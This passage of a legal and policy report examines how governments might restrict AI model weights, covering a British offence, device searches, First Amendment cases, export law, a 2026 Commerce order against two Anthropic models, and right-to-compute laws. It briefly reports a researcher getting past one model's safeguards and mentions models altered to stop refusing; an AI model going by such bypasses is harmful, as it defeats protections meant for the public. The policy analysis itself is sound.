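Britain has gone further than any of these proposals in one narrow area by making it a crime to possess certain AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," sexual abuse images of children. "Thing" includes programs and electronic information, so the term covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

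The offence did not take effect when the Act became law, and in July 2026 the government's legislation website still marked it as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The website gave the same status to the matching Scottish offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*.

The offence depends on the purpose for which somebody made or adapted the model, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the person who had it intended to make images with it. Nor does it have to prove that they knew what the file was, but the accused can avoid conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect. Another defence protects people who received the file without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A website operator that stores such a file for a user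 isn't liable if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets offenders who take an off-the-shelf model and train it on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. A general image model that an offender could misuse, but that nobody has adapted for the purpose, is therefore outside the offence, even though offenders start from such models. Another section of the Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making and supplying tools that produce fake intimate images.

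This makes the British offence a poor precedent for banning general models. A model trained to produce child abuse images has no lawful use apart from testing and investigation, so a ban hardly affects lawful users, and somebody who has one will usually know what it is. A general model has many lawful uses, and its owner can't easily tell whether its hacking ability is above some level, since even government testers find this hard to measure.

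A legislature could write a similar offence for biological weapons by banning models that somebody has deliberately trained to help make them, with exceptions for approved laboratories. Few lawful users would object. But the ban would miss a model that learned the same material during ordinary training, and it would be hard to apply to the thousands of models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. Those models will answer a question about poisons, but also a novelist's question about a murder, so nobody can infer a criminal purpose from the missing refusals alone.

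### Finding a model on a private computer

Taking down a download page, supervising cloud companies and checking the location of chips don't affect a copy already on a private computer. A limit built into chips could slow the model down, but only after the owner bought new hardware with that limit. Only a rule against possession or private use would apply directly to the existing copy, and the authorities would have to find the file to enforce it.

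Besides answering the constitutional objections, they would need a legal power to open the device, a list of banned models and a way to recognise altered versions. The same British Act allows a similar search for abuse images at the border. Officers may require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it contains such images. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files with a police database of known images. Officers can arrest a person who refuses without reasonable cause, and they can seize the device for a full examination.

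The method finds only what is already in the database, so it would miss newly made images, as the government acknowledges in the factsheet. Like the hashes in the Senate's defence bill, a scan for models would find exact copies but miss fine-tuned ones. Even after finding a model, the authorities would have to establish whether the owner had a lawful reason to keep it.

Border searches also reach few people. In trials before the law changed, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent, or about 31, produced useful intelligence. Officers had probably chosen travellers they already had doubts about, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public. If a million people had a banned general model and police searched 1,000 of them a year, each owner would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being searched each year.

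An automatic scan of every computer would reach far more people. Apple announced a similar plan in 2021, under which iPhones would compare photographs with known abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. A search for models would be more intrusive because it would have to cover files that may never leave the computer, whereas Apple's check applied only to photographs being uploaded to its servers.

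Without such a scan, police would have to rely on download records, tips or evidence from another investigation. A download record shows that someone downloaded a file, but not that they still have it. Someone who makes abuse images often leaves other evidence that can justify a search, such as the images themselves or messages to other offenders. Someone who uses a banned general model to summarise letters leaves no comparable evidence, so police would seldom have grounds to search their computer.

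## Checking the legal limits: free speech, export law and the right to compute

Before police could search anyone's computer for a banned model, a legislature would have to pass the ban and the courts would have to uphold it. In the United States, the main obstacle would be the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Export law and state "right to compute" laws also come up, but neither covers as much as its name suggests.

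### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption software as a munition. According to Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The department refused permission for both the source code (the version of a program that people write and read) and an academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the code was speech, just as the paper was. That made the licence requirement a prior restraint, a rule that forces people to get official permission before they speak, which courts distrust more than punishment afterwards.

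In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will and that applicants could not get a prompt decision from a judge. The panel ruled only on source code and left open the status of object code, the version a computer runs. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so *Bernstein*, though famous, is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place.

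*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials would let him export a printed chapter containing the code but required a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. An appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court added that judges must consider what the code does, and sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

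A year later, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* dealt with DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs, which Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech, even as object code, but upheld an order to take it down. Because the law was aimed at what DeCSS did when somebody ran it, the court applied intermediate scrutiny. The government only had to show that the law served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and didn't burden much more speech than necessary. Most laws aimed at the content of speech face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, and few survive.

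### Whether weights are speech

Weights resemble source code in that researchers publish them to share results, other researchers study them, and the developer's training choices shape the whole file. But a programmer can learn how Snuffle scrambles a message by reading its source code, while someone who reads Beam's 501 billion numbers learns almost nothing, and no person chose those numbers one by one. In both respects weights are closer to object code. *Bernstein* did not decide whether object code is protected speech, and *Corley* protected it only weakly.

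Legal writers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects language models. An essay in Lawfare argues that the models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" and to receive strict scrutiny because they are models of human expression, though it admits this is contestable. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still expect a restriction on releasing open models to count as a prior restraint. That conclusion presumably runs against Scher's own preferences, since Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would limit private hardware.

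Whether the First Amendment protects a model's output is a separate question. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT may tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle even if nobody at OpenAI thinks so. On that view, the answer isn't one person's communication to another. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, would still give such output the weaker protection that covers tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for full protection, partly because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.

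The purpose of a safety rule may matter more than whether model weights count as speech. If a government restricts a model because it can break into networks, *Corley* points towards intermediate scrutiny even if weights are speech. Biology is more difficult because the danger lies largely in what the model tells its user, so a restriction looks more like a ban on information. Biology may therefore have both the strongest safety case and the strongest speech objection, although the government's interest in preventing a pandemic is about as compelling as an interest can be.

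Minnesota has passed a law against "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to make people appear naked, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block it. In *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Gellis, Masnick writes that such apps deserve contempt but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The pending case could show how courts treat a ban on an AI tool defined by what it can do.

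### Protections a licensing scheme would need

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because if the government omits the protections and a court later decides that weights are speech, the whole scheme could fail.

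The Supreme Court set out most of the relevant protections in cases about film censors and parade permits, especially *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Applied to weights, they would look like this:

1. Officials decide by clear, published standards, so they can't refuse a developer they merely dislike.
2. They decide within a short, fixed time.
3. If they want to block publication, they go to court promptly and carry the burden of proving that the law allows it.
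4. The court also decides quickly.

Under these protections, the government could still block a dangerous model, but it would have to produce its evidence, which is hard to do if the tests are classified. A judge could examine the results in private, but the developer would struggle to answer evidence it hadn't seen.

### Publishing a model and running one

In all three software cases, people wanted to publish something. Someone who runs a model at home is mostly using a tool and may not be communicating with anyone, so the speech claim is weaker. Salib's comparison with loudspeakers fits well here. The law protects loudspeakers because people speak through them, but a town can still limit the volume.

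The home user has some free-speech claim, though, because people use models to write and to find and read information. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films in his home, even though it could punish someone for selling them. Barthold's argument about receiving ideas belongs to the same tradition. But the Court later allowed states to punish private possession of sexual images of children, because of the harm done in making them, and it has never applied *Stanley* to a tool that can be used to attack someone else's computer.

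To challenge a ban on publishing model weights, home users would have to rely mainly on the developer's right to publish them or on their own right to receive them. The developer's right is doubtful if the developer is a Chinese company abroad.

### What export law covers

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending a controlled file abroad is an export. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, and the rules call this a deemed export.

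Published information is generally outside these controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exemption for widely disseminated software to First Amendment values of free access to information. But the exemption is a regulation, so Commerce can narrow it, as it did in 2020 for files used to 3-D print guns. Those files can need a licence even when somebody posts them online. A government that wanted to control open weights might copy that exception, and would then face the *Bernstein* argument.

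Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that the January 2025 export rule on AI explicitly targeted only closed models, not open ones. The rule, issued in President Biden's last week in office, created control category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Gomes reports that several analysts called the exemption for published weights a paradox or a loophole. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply.

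The exemption had a practical reason, since an export licence for open weights would work much like a ban on publishing them. To keep a public download from foreigners, a developer would have to check everyone's identity, which Just Security argues would destroy open access. Cremean (2025) adds in *AI Export Controls* that when Commerce puts an emerging technology on its control list, the law requires it to consider foreign development of that technology, the effect on American research, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. A control on weights that thousands of foreigners already have would do little to limit their spread.

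### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the government tried a new approach. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a model meant for the general public, on 9 June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way past those safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

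At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model anywhere in the world. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites Bloomberg for the threat in its headline. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

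The two sides described the danger differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Outsiders had too little evidence to judge between the two accounts.

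The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence, without the usual public process. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending export controls to AI models and to access to them unprecedented. Harvard Law Review points out that the provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the order covered nearly every foreigner. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had met the law's consultation and notice requirements for emerging technologies.

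More fundamentally, it was unclear whether anyone had exported anything, because a person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Harvard Law Review predicts that the government will reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. It argues that this reply is unconvincing, because engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, and the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to cover foreign access to controlled technology over the internet, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such access.

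On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government was already retreating, and on 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to give federal officials frontier models to test before release, and to help develop a common scale for rating how severe methods of defeating safeguards are. In its letter of 26 June, the government had also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

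Legion then dropped its suit, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports, so no court ruled on the order. Challenges to export rules on software often end this way. *Bernstein* lost its importance when the government relaxed the encryption rules. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, officials argued that a case about 3-D gun files was moot because the State Department no longer regulated them. The government can use a doubtful power for a few weeks, get a concession and withdraw before a judge examines that power.

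### What the order means for published weights

The order worked only because Anthropic still controlled the servers. Khawam, who starts from this episode, makes the same distinction between hosted and published models. To restrict the weights themselves under export law, a government has to act before the developer posts them.

At that stage, the government's case could be stronger than it was against Anthropic. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself, but considers access to a hosted model a doubtful fit. Commerce might send an American developer a letter the day before a planned release, arguing that a public download amounts to export to the whole world. The developer could reply that the rules exempt published software and that the letter is a prior restraint. Nobody knows who would win, but the delay alone could matter to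 a small company.

Export law's exemption for published software applies once the weights are public, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked it even for its hosted models. A person in Ohio who runs a downloaded model on a laptop isn't exporting anything. Export law also doesn't restrict downloading Kimi K3 from China, which is closer to an import.

The episode did have one effect on open models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and cited the order as evidence that people can't rely on American models. Zhipu had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right about hosted access.

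### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. Any government restriction on people's ability to privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is close to strict scrutiny. The definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers a laptop with a model on it. A home user in Montana can get strong protection without proving that weights are speech.

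The law defines a compelling interest as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that can't be achieved by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, dealing with nuisances from data centres, and requiring operators of critical infrastructure to plan for the risks of AI that controls their facilities. The list is open-ended, so a state could argue that preventing a biological attack also qualifies, but it would have to show why a narrower rule wouldn't be enough.

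The words "for lawful purposes" leave a gap. If Montana made it a crime to possess a certain model, a prosecutor could argue that no use of it was lawful. A court might well reject that reading because it would make the protection nearly worthless, but the text doesn't rule it out. The legislature could also amend the law or pass a later one that overrides it.

The idea has spread to other states. Legislators in Ohio introduced a similar bill in 2025, and some in New Hampshire proposed a constitutional amendment, which would be stronger because it would bind the legislature. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version. A bill has no legal force until it passes, so anyone relying on such a right would need to check the law in their own state.

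None of these state laws can stop Congress from banning a model, because under the U.S. Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state statutes and constitutions. Federal agents could enforce such a ban in Montana. The state could refuse to help them, which might matter because federal agencies often rely on local police.

### A ban on possessing models above a capability line

Suppose Congress made it a crime, starting in 2028, to possess the weights of any model that scores above a set level on a federal test of hacking or biology.

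Congress probably has the power to regulate private possession. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let it ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. The government couldn't rely on export law, since a person who keeps a file isn't sending it anywhere. Montana's law wouldn't protect the owner from a federal limit. The dispute would be mainly about the First Amendment and fair treatment of the accused.

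On speech, the government would rely on *Corley* to argue that the ban concerns what a model does, and preventing serious attacks is clearly a substantial interest. Its case would be weakest on the ban's breadth, which would cover hospitals and safety researchers as well as criminals. A court would ask why a narrower rule, such as a ban on misuse or exemptions for approved laboratories, was not enough. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, considers the federal government's path to regulating open weights narrow even for rules that don't make possession an offence.

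Fair notice might be the bigger problem, because owners can't easily tell how capable a model is, and fine-tuning could make a lawful model illegal. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Staples v. United States* (1994), which involved a rifle that somebody had altered to fire automatically. It held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew about the feature that made the gun illegal. If courts read the same requirement into the model ban, prosecutors would have to show that the accused knew what the model could do. A published list of banned models would help prove this only for exact copies.

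Congress could punish people for keeping a copy after the ban began, but not for having had one before. It would therefore have to give owners time to delete their files, and should tell them how to handle backups. Owners might also claim compensation, though courts have often rejected such claims when a legislature outlaws a dangerous item.

Congress could make the law more likely to survive a court challenge by naming specific models, requiring proof of knowledge, and exempting research and defence. A ban on publication would avoid most of the problems with notice and private searches, because it would apply to a few developers who test their own models. But it would face the prior-restraint objection directly.
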